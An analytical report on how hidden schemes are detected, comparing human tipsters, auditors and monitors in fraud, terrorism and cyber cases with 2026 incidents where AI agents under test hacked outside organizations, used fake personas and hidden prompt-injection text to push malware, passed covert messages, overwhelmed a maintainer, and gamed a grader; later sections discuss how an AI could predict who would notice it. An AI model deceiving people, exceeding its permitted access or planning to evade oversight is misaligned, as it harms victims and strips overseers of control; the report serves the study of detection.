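Fraudsters, terrorists and spies try to avoid detection, as some rogue AIs would, and investigators have recorded how the ones they caught were discovered. Human observers do better in these records than in the studies of doctors and bail judges. But the records need careful reading, because they include only schemes that somebody eventually uncovered.

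### Who noticed frauds and plots

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a biennial survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, and automated monitoring of transactions and data only 3%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

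The typical fraud uncovered by a tip had lasted 12 months, though, compared with 7 months for one caught by automated monitoring. The comparison also slightly understates what the software can do, because in most regions only about half of the defrauded organizations proactively monitored their data.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities stopped 68 in advance. The first clue came from members of the public in 20 of those 68 cases, state or local police in 15, federal law enforcement in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13.

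*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) later compiled a larger set of extremist crimes and plots in the United States from 1990 to 2021. Among foiled plots to kill or injure at least four people, 33% reached the police through tips from the community and another 10% through family or friends. Informants and undercover agents accounted for 25%, and police surveillance for about 2%.

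The highest figure comes from a study of more than 600 plots for mass attacks in public places, with political or personal motives. Public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots, according to *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, the US Office of Justice Programs' summary of that study.

| Source | Cases | Share uncovered by tips or public reports |
|---|---|---|
| ACFE | Workplace frauds | 43% |
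| Strom and colleagues | Foiled terrorist plots, 1999–2009 | 29% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Foiled mass-casualty plots by extremists, 1990–2021 | 43% |
| Office of Justice Programs | Foiled mass attacks of all kinds | Almost two-thirds |

### What the samples leave out

ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It counted a case only if the investigation was over and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it, so the survey leaves out undetected and unsolved frauds. The 43% is therefore the share of discovered frauds that tips uncovered, and tips uncover a smaller share of all frauds. If half of all frauds go undiscovered (a figure assumed for illustration), that smaller share is just over a fifth.

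Strom and colleagues worked from public sources, so they probably missed plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret and plots that the plotters abandoned. They also left out small attacks on property, including more than 135 by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities stopped beforehand. Including these would have lowered the share of plots stopped from 79% to less than a third. The researchers had reason to exclude these attacks, since arson at an empty building site gets less police attention than a plan to kill people. But a rogue AI's early steps, such as copying files or renting servers, may look more like minor property crime than like a bombing.

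ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. But these signs were identified in hindsight, and the survey gives no figure for how many honest employees show the same signs. The typical fraud still lasted a year, so colleagues did not see the signs, did not understand them or did not report them.

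### What the tipsters knew

Much of what people reported was explicit knowledge of a plot rather than tacit knowledge. In 12 of the 68 foiled terrorist plots, somebody outside the police learned of a specific plan and reported it. In another 12, a plotter tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an informant or undercover agent. Only one case began with someone noticing possible surveillance of a target, although public vigilance campaigns tend to emphasise this kind of behaviour.

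Irving, writing for the research organization RAND, describes a woman who called for help after reading her grandson's plans to attack a school. She saw the plans because she was close to him, and she needed no special skill to understand them.

The authorities also caught few plotters by connecting scattered clues. Links to other investigations or to intelligence databases triggered the full investigation in only 3 of the 68 cases, though the number might be higher if secret cases were included. Dahl (2011) similarly argues in *The Plots that Failed* that most plots fail because the authorities get precise information about a specific plan, usually from ground-level domestic work. This weakens the case for trying to catch a rogue AI by combining the doubts of different workers, such as a clerk and a porter.

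Police found six of the 68 plots while dealing with something unrelated, such as a traffic stop or a parole violation. These cases are closer to that of an electrician who finds a rogue AI while checking a breaker. Such discoveries are encouraging because the plotters could not have foreseen the encounter, but they depend heavily on luck.

### Four discoveries

Some of the best-known discoveries in computer security and fraud depended on knowledge that the attacker lacked. They show what each of the four kinds of knowledge can do and how much machines helped people.

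Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, caught a hacker through a detail specific to his workplace. In August 1986 he noticed a 75-cent discrepancy in the laboratory's computer accounts (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*). Stoll (1988) explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that someone had created an account without a billing address, so an accounting program written at the laboratory could not balance the accounts. The intruder knew to switch off accounting systems where he could, but may not have known about this one.

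Stoll and his colleagues investigated the 75-cent discrepancy, which most offices would have written off. Soon afterwards, a government security centre told them that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the centre's computers. They watched the intruder for ten months as he tried to enter about 450 computers and succeeded with more than 30. Stoll wrote that "almost nobody except LBL [the laboratory] detected him". In 1989 West German authorities announced the arrest of three hackers accused of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviet Union.

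How the staff communicated may be more useful to overseers of AI than how they found the intruder. He had full control of their computers and searched their email, so they discussed him in meetings and by telephone. The printers that recorded his keystrokes were wired to the incoming lines, so he could not see them from inside the system. The staff also sent a few false emails to make him feel safe.

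The security company FireEye discovered a breach in 2020 because an employee knew a much smaller piece of private information, which phone was their own. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that thousands of organizations used to manage their networks. At FireEye, they logged in with an employee's stolen password and tried to register a new phone in that person's name to receive the security codes needed for access. According to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), the system automatically alerted the employee and the security team, and the employee said the phone belonged to somebody else.

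Asking settled whose phone it was faster than any log analysis could have. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so the team could easily have ignored this one. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Senator Mark Warner said the wider intrusion would still have been undetected if FireEye had not reported it.

But by then the hackers had spent months in the network. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying the hackers might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. No one noticed them until they did something that directly involved an employee.

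Bloomberg reported that in July 2024 a Ferrari executive received messages, then a call, from someone claiming to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition and imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

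The question worked because it was unexpected and relied on knowledge the two men shared. If Vigna had recommended the book in writing, the question would not have worked against a caller who had read those messages. An AI agent with access to both men's phones might have given the right title.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor after noticing that a computer was behaving oddly, much as an operator might notice that a pump sounds wrong. He was measuring a database's performance on a test version of Linux and wanted little other activity on the machine. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power, and that logging in took about half a second longer than it should. He also remembered an odd error from tests a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, where somebody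 had planted the backdoor. It could have let its owner take control of affected machines.

The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had made useful contributions to the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. The backdoor contained checks to make it hard to study with debugging tools. When it caused errors in one kind of automated test, the attacker released a new version to hide them. The attacker had prepared for several kinds of detection, but not for an engineer who would be bothered by a half-second delay.

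Freund said the discovery required many coincidences, so it probably shouldn't count as evidence that such attacks usually fail. If the backdoor had been faster, he might never have looked. Nobody knows how many better-made backdoors are still in use.

Machines helped in all these cases except Ferrari's. Stoll had an accounting program, FireEye had an automatic alert, and Freund had tools for measuring where the processor spent its time. People knew enough to see that an odd reading was worth pursuing. If a rogue AI had altered the readings first, Stoll and FireEye might have had nothing to pursue.

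### When people were present and it did not help

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The criminals had faked all of them using existing recordings. The employee sent about $25 million in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with headquarters.

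The Ferrari executive and the Arup employee both had doubts. The executive tested his with a question that only the man being impersonated could be expected to answer. The Arup employee saw several familiar faces, which looked like confirmation, but one group of criminals controlled them all, so the extra faces added almost no evidence. Hong Kong police said the fake colleagues mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee. One unexpected question might have been enough to expose the fraud, at least with the technology of early 2024.

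People who worked beside the machines at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant failed to detect the Stuxnet worm. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while sending the control room normal readings it had recorded earlier. This is much like the vault with the altered camera feed, except that engineers could walk into the hall and see that centrifuges were breaking. According to the journalist Kim Zetter's history of the attack, international inspectors noticed in early 2010 that workers were replacing an unusual number of centrifuges.

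But centrifuges of this type broke often anyway, and faulty parts or clumsy operators were reasonable explanations. The engineers at Natanz had physical evidence that something was wrong but no good reason to blame the software. A small Belarusian antivirus company identified the worm in June 2010 by examining a computer, after a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting.

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration deployed officers at airports across the country to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and pick some out for further screening. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the programme had cost about $900 million. The office reviewed research covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people who judge deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only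 slightly better. One analysis it cited put their accuracy at 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The auditors also found that officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, which suggests that they were not all looking for the same thing. In an earlier report, from 2010, the office found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had travelled through airports with the programme, but it could not determine whether officers had observed them. When the office examined the programme again in 2017, the agency had revised its list to 36 behavioural signs but still had no valid evidence for 28 of them.

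Freund knew how long a login should take and the Ferrari executive knew his boss, but the airport officers were looking at strangers. The officers also rarely learned whether a passenger they let through was dangerous, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. A guard told to watch for "suspicious behaviour" around AI systems would be in much the same position.

### One real report in 68

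Even observers who do know what is normal produce false alarms. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, and each month 1% of them report something that turns out to be harmless. That makes 100 reports. In the same month, five people each witness one real incident, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. On average this adds 1.5 reports, so the share of reports that are real is

1.5 / (100 + 1.5) ≈ 1.5%

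or about one in 68. This assumes a real incident every month. If there is only one a year, the firm will receive about 1,200 harmless reports for every 1.5 real ones, and the share falls to roughly one in 800.

If each of the five witnesses has a 30% chance of reporting the incident and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The firm will therefore probably receive the warning, but will have difficulty finding it among the other warnings it receives.

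Suppose the firm then checks each report quickly, dismissing 90% of the harmless ones and, by mistake, 20% of the real ones. That leaves 10 harmless reports and an average of 1.2 real ones, so about one in nine will be real. If the checks fail independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one report of the incident survives. A firm of this size could spend an hour on each of 100 reports. But the check may dismiss more than 20% of the real ones, since a rogue AI may have prepared an innocent explanation for whoever does the checking.

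Police forces have faced the same problem on a larger scale. Strom and colleagues describe a review of more than 1.3 million emergency calls made in Washington, DC, over 20 months. More than 40,000 calls concerned a suspicious person or vehicle. The reviewers judged that fewer than 200 might be connected to terrorism, and they confirmed none of those as real cases. Officers who responded to such calls usually found nobody there.

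In interviews for the same project, local agencies admitted that they tended to forward any report that looked even slightly suspicious, and complained that they rarely learned what became of it. Forwarding all these reports protects the agency from blame but leaves the sorting to people who know less about the place. Without feedback, the observers also get no better at judging the next case.

A firm can avoid much of this trouble when reports are easy to check. FireEye's security team could settle the question of the phone by asking one person, so it could tolerate many false alarms. A technician's report that a server room is warm is also easy to check if somebody can walk down the corridor. A vague feeling that an AI agent has been behaving oddly for weeks is much harder to check, and a busy manager will be tempted to put it aside.

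Irving cites earlier research showing that people who worry about a potential attacker are much more likely to talk to that person, or do nothing, than to report their concerns. Some reports reach the authorities but make no difference. Strom and colleagues found that clues had existed in 7 of the 18 plots that reached execution, and that in 4 of these the authorities had failed to follow the clues up fully or share them. Before the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the bomber's father had told American officials about his son's extremist views.

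### What carries over to an AI

Many tips depend on human weaknesses that an AI may not have. A plotter boasts to friends, leaves plans where his grandmother can read them, or confesses when drunk. An embezzler buys a car he could not afford on his salary. An AI has no salary, and several copies of one model could coordinate without a disgruntled member, a jealous spouse or a need to celebrate. Many of the signs behind the encouraging tip figures would therefore be absent.

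It is less clear how much an AI would gain from working alone. Among the terrorist plots that Strom and colleagues studied, individuals carried out nearly 30% of theirs and groups carried out 16%, which suggests that fewer participants mean fewer leaks. But Jensen and colleagues, whose data also include property crimes, found that plots were more likely to succeed when the perpetrators had denser connections to other extremists. Accomplices may bring useful help as well as risk. A rogue AI could run many copies of itself to try to get the help of a large group while keeping the secrecy of one person.

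An AI that needs people for physical work would face some of the same risks as a human plotter. It would have to find a driver, a landlord or a technician, and some of the people it approached might report it. The best precedent is probably the 12 terrorist plots that failed because a plotter approached an informant or undercover agent. Police or AI companies could pose as willing helpers online, much as undercover agents do now. An AI could reduce the risk by giving each helper a small, innocent-looking job, but then it would have to find more helpers.

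People who don't know that they work for an AI could still report an odd employer. Someone whose client pays well, never meets anyone and wants equipment delivered to an empty building may suspect ordinary fraud and call the police. The report can be useful even if the guess is wrong, as Stoll's was when he first suspected a student prankster. But as at Natanz, a wrong explanation can also end the inquiry if investigators look only for a human culprit.

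The reporting system would also need to change, because a rogue AI, unlike most embezzlers, may be able to read or delete reports sent by web form or email. In ACFE's survey, 46% of whistleblowers who used a formal channel used a web form, 34% used email and 23% telephoned (some used more than one). Formal channels do seem to help, since organizations that had them typically discovered frauds after 11 months and the others after 17. For suspicions about an AI, though, a firm would do better to copy Stoll's colleagues and give its staff a person to visit or telephone.

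## Who noticed when AI agents misbehaved in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers or tried to deceive strangers. These incidents are more direct evidence of who would notice a rogue AI than cases involving human fraudsters and spies.

These incidents are an imperfect match for rogue AI. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests and pursuing the task their operators had set, but used methods nobody had approved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An AI hiding a purpose of its own would probably be harder to notice than these agents.

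### An alarm in London and a student in Texas

On the morning of 28 July, security software at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. Staff had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

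AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, partly with software and partly by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. The activity had begun on 25 July and went on for about three days before the alarm. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

Outside the institute, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, also noticed. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with on the code-sharing site GitHub to improve his résumé. Reuters reports that he came across the proposed change to a program called myNetwork, realised it contained hidden malware and posted a public warning.

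The agent replied, under the name it was using, that the change was harmless. It also created a second account, for a supposed German engineer called Lena Brandt, who agreed. The agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would look independent, according to a diagram of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). The criminals who defrauded Arup used a similar trick when they filled a video meeting with fake colleagues.

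The replies nearly persuaded Demir, who told Reuters that they "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help him evaluate it. Both checks supported his first opinion. The creator of myNetwork eventually agreed with him and refused the change.

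Demir probably noticed before AISI did. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm, and by then the agent had already argued with him and invented an engineer to take its side. He warned the one person who could refuse the code, which was enough to protect the program's users but not to stop the agent. His warning didn't alert AISI because he didn't know that AISI was involved, or even that he was dealing with an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said.

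Demir was new to the project and had very little local knowledge, so this case should not count as a success for it. His advantage was that he could read code. Models can also do that, and the code was on a public page where an AI reviewer could have read it.

But the agent had not planned for an observer like him. It had researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and written to them under false names. It had no reason to research a student in Texas who needed something for his résumé. The episode is therefore better evidence that an AI can't anticipate every possible observer than that people know things it could never learn.

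Being human may also have helped Demir. While investigating, he found that the agent had posted a message containing hidden instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant. Such instructions can take control of an AI assistant, but a person who finds them just sees a suspicious message. Independent detection requires reviewers who are vulnerable to different tricks, and AI and human reviewers somewhat meet that requirement.

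People who check their doubts with an AI, as he did with Claude, are less independent of AI than they look. Mythos 5 is also a version of Claude, and if the chatbot had shared whatever made the agent call its code harmless, it could have led him to drop a correct suspicion. In this case the chatbot gave the right answer, and he had also tested the code himself.

AISI wrote that in several cases the agents had failed only narrowly, with the outcome "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It meant this as a warning that a more capable agent might succeed. Human vigilance did work here, but it depended on a student who had spare time and the confidence to contradict two apparent strangers.

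### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had been seeing signs of trouble since the spring:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and also saw agents using the internet without permission.
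- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal software library as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4–5 July:** the agents used the library so heavily that it stopped working. Another alert followed, and the staff who responded found signs of a serious intrusion and took the library offline.
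- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.

One team had seen agents' messages in May, and the staff on call had identified the message board in June. But OpenAI admits that in early July the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". So people had recognised at least some of what the signs meant, but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it.

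A plain sentence such as "the agents are leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet" would have been enough, so tacit knowledge wasn't the obstacle.

The signs probably seemed less alarming because the test required agents to attack computer systems, so staff who saw what looked like an attack could assume it was part of the test. The engineers at Natanz were in a similar position because they knew that centrifuges often broke. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

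Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". It uses language models to sort through security data, and a combination of signals that the models picked out revealed the break-in. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

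This is the clearest success for AI monitors among the incidents of 2026. It is evidence against the worry that AI systems will generally overlook each other's misconduct, though one case isn't enough to tell how often they do. People may have been slower to respond than the monitors. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

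Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it, but not whose. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents again, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face about these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

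Software found both parts of the story, and people connected them by talking to each other about eight weeks after the sightings in May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

### Break-ins nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began on 23 July and had found three by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organizations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found this behaviour in six.

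The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

These cases are useful because Anthropic found them by searching every run, without depending on the victims. Unlike the records of fraud and terrorism, such a search can turn up cases that no bystander noticed. Bystanders noticed neither of these two cases, which is discouraging, but two is a very small sample. The models also needed only basic techniques to get in, so these organizations were probably less well guarded than most.

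In one of the incidents, Claude published a malicious software package in a public library for programmers. The library's security software removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic did not learn that Claude had published the package until the company searched its records in July.

Even when an agent's action reaches people, they may not ask where it came from. Suppose an agent sent the police a false tip and they marked it as spam. The police get plenty of worthless tips, so one more would give them no reason to suspect an AI. Marking it as spam would keep it from misleading an investigation, but like Demir, they would have dealt with the problem without finding out what had caused it.

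Anthropic's training records contain evidence both for and against relying on human judgement to detect misbehaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. This would stand out only to someone who knew what the tasks contained. This and other signs suggested that the model was learning to please a grader rather than do the work, so Anthropic discarded three days of training.

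By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that seemed to reward cheating, and human reviewers checked the warnings. The reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June, when they let the test continue after an automated alarm. Staff who can dismiss a monitor's warnings can make detection worse as well as better. Staff who can only add warnings may waste time, but they can't make the firm miss a threat that a monitor has caught.

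### An eager newcomer at Fedora

Local knowledge mattered most in an incident at Fedora, an open-source version of the Linux operating system whose contributors track faults through a public list of bug reports. On 7 April, the account of a contributor called Nathan Giovannini started changing the priority of a report for no obvious reason. He had been reporting bugs since at least 2016, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), so the account had a genuine history.

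AI Beat (2026), a website covering AI, credits another contributor, Yanko Kaneti, with noticing the suspicious changes and flagging them in a chat channel. On 27 May, Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, raised the matter on Fedora's mailing lists. This was about seven weeks after the first odd change, but only 15 days after the account began misbehaving regularly.

Williamson complained mostly that the agent had broken Fedora's customs. It had assigned dozens of bugs to Giovannini's account, although in Fedora a bug is assigned to someone with the authority to fix it there. It had also closed reports as soon as it proposed a fix or another project accepted one, whereas Fedora keeps a report open until the fix has reached its own users. A programmer who had never worked on Fedora would see nothing wrong with either practice.

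These customs were documented to some extent. Williamson wanted to link to the page that explains when to close a bug, but found that the page was broken. He already knew the rule, but an agent that relied on the documentation might not have known it.

Fedora's formal rules were less help. Its policy already required people to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the results. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* points out that this policy could not deal with an agent working through somebody else's account.

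Later that day, someone writing as Giovannini replied that his passwords had been stolen and he had not been running the agent. Williamson was not convinced, because the GitHub account the writer gave as his own was an hour old and his emails "do not read much like previous emails you have sent". The Ferrari executive noticed something similar about his supposed boss's voice. But Williamson also saw that the emails' technical headers had changed, which software could have checked just as well.

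Williamson knew the project and its members well enough to tell that something was wrong, but he could not tell what had happened. He listed three possibilities: Giovannini was telling the truth, Giovannini had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled Giovannini's email. The question remained open, and so did whether this was a rogue AI, since the agent may have been doing what somebody wanted.

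The team behind Anaconda, the Fedora installer, dealt with the agent more directly but did less well at detecting it. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, wrote that they had spent a lot of time reviewing changes from what looked like an eager new contributor. The account began to look odd after a while, though its answers were always "a bit weird, but still plausible".

Williamson said that when a maintainer objected to one incorrect fix, the agent sent justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Another developer, Eric Sandeen, looked briefly at the underlying code and could not see why the agent claimed its change would prevent a crash. The Anaconda team reversed the change, but Kolman told Fedora's developers that two of the agent's contributions had already gone out in a new version.

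Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, but Kolman pointed out that an AI attempting something like the XZ Utils backdoor, which also came from a helpful newcomer, might look very similar.

The maintainer and Demir both had doubts, and in both cases an agent responded with confident explanations. Demir could resolve his doubts by running the code, and he wanted to, but the maintainer had other work waiting. A popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to an expert quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), but some now get hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours, a hundred reports would keep one person busy for five to twenty working weeks.

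One tired maintainer is poor evidence of how persuasive AI is in general, which experiments can measure better. But an agent doesn't need to be especially persuasive if it can keep replying with almost no effort until the other person gives up. This is a problem for human detection even when people have good knowledge, because they have to spend time defending it.

### Comparing the observers

| Where | Who or what noticed first | Sign | Time taken | Unwritten or off-network knowledge |
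|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside AISI | Security software | Unusual data transfers | About 3 days | None apparent |
| myNetwork (AISI's agent) | Demir, a student | Malware in a proposed change | Less than a day and a half | Little; mainly general coding skill |
| Inside OpenAI | Staff | Agents' messages and forbidden internet use | About 2 weeks | Little; they could have described it plainly |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | AI that sorts security data | Several signals in combination | A few days | None apparent |
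| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic's own review | Records of old test runs | Up to 3 months | None apparent |
| Fedora | Kaneti, a contributor | Odd changes to bug reports | About 7 weeks | Project customs; later, a contributor's writing style |

People detected some incidents first and machines detected others, and neither was consistently faster. The longest delay was in Anthropic's tests, where nobody had been looking for incidents. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three in about a day.

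Fedora is the only case in which unwritten knowledge clearly mattered. People who knew the organization could see that the agent was breaking its customs, and personal familiarity made Williamson doubt the emails. Demir and the staff at OpenAI noticed things that a suitable program could also have noticed. None of these discoveries began with a person seeing, hearing or smelling something wrong in a building.

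People were more useful for passing on information than the table suggests. They had to be willing to tell someone else, but they didn't need training in spotting rogue AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face contacted each other and found that they were investigating the same agents. When a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, the outside testing firm, Irregular, told Meta, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Mann, who reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, learned of it from people familiar with the matter.

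### What kinds of incident come to light

The table does not show that physical observation is useless, because the test incidents all happened in software, where computers record nearly every step an agent takes and the records are easy to search afterwards. Anthropic could look back through 141,006 runs, but nobody could do the same for everything that passed through a loading dock since April. None of these agents did anything like paying a driver or having a technician rewire a rack, which would leave fewer records and give bystanders more to notice.

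The incidents are also a poor test of whether people catch what AI monitors miss, because there was often no suitable monitor. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's test incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Demir caught an agent that AISI was not watching closely. It is unclear whether a good monitor would have missed the agent or reported it before he did.

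AISI and Anthropic have since introduced or begun building monitors that can intervene during a test. If these work, they will stop the obvious cases, and bystanders will mainly encounter those the monitors missed. People's record of catching misbehavior in 2026 may therefore overstate how useful they will be alongside better monitors.

Some of the incidents are also connected. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and that Irregular, which ran the test, was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The way Irregular sets up tests may therefore explain several of the cases. OpenAI's disclosure also led to others, because it prompted Anthropic to start searching. The run of announcements in the summer partly reflects when companies looked, and there may be more incidents in records that nobody has searched.

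Most of these agents did not try very hard to hide from the people running them. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation and generally behaved as though they were. The agent that argued with Demir came closest to real concealment. After he challenged it, it altered its earlier work to look harmless, but he had already read the original.

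## Whether an AI can predict what people will notice

Demir caught AISI's agent partly because it had researched the project's maintainers but not him. Before acting, a more careful AI could try to predict what a particular person knows, whether she will notice what it does, and how likely it is that anyone will. It may not need to be good at all three, because an estimate of the overall risk of being caught may be enough even if it can't predict who would catch it.

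### What a particular person knows

People reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

Researchers had nine models guess facts such as age, occupation and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, where a coin flip would be right about half the time. A guess counted as right if it agreed with the researchers, who had read the same comments and could also search the web. GPT-4 therefore nearly matched a careful human reader, at about a hundredth of the cost. When software removed place names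 and other identifying details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

Newer systems can often identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. But these users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

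An AI could use such methods to learn that an electrician has spent fifteen years in data centres and worries about overheating cable, but it might have to get her to tell it which rack in her building always runs warm. Staab and colleagues also built chatbots that steered friendly conversations towards personal facts. When the chatbots talked to simulated users who had been told to reveal nothing, their guesses were right 59% of the time.

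### Whether she will notice

Predicting what someone will do is harder than working out who they are. Park, Zou and colleagues made the most thorough attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and have since updated it with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The model then imitated each person in answering 150 questions from a long-running national survey.

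| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and her answers to other questions | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves, so 79.5% is a more sensible ceiling than 100%. The best simulation reached 92% of that ceiling, but giving everybody the most common answer reaches 75% of it. Two hours of interview and a set of questionnaires therefore took the model about two-thirds of the way from knowing nothing about an individual to predicting her answers as well as she can herself.

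The interviews didn't help predict how people played economic games for real money. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 for people's own second attempt. This is probably the more relevant result, since a rogue AI needs to know what the electrician will do, which may differ from what she would tell a pollster.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed personal data barely improved a model's predictions of what a person would do or say. It tested digital twins, which are models that each imitate one real person, and gave each twin that person's answers to more than 500 questions. It then compared the twins with their humans in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect and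 random answers score 0.629. A model given only demographics scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734.

The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. The same kind of twins had looked better in an earlier test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy there as 71.7%, or 87.7% of people's own consistency. Without a baseline, readers can easily mistake such a score for evidence of knowledge about the individual.

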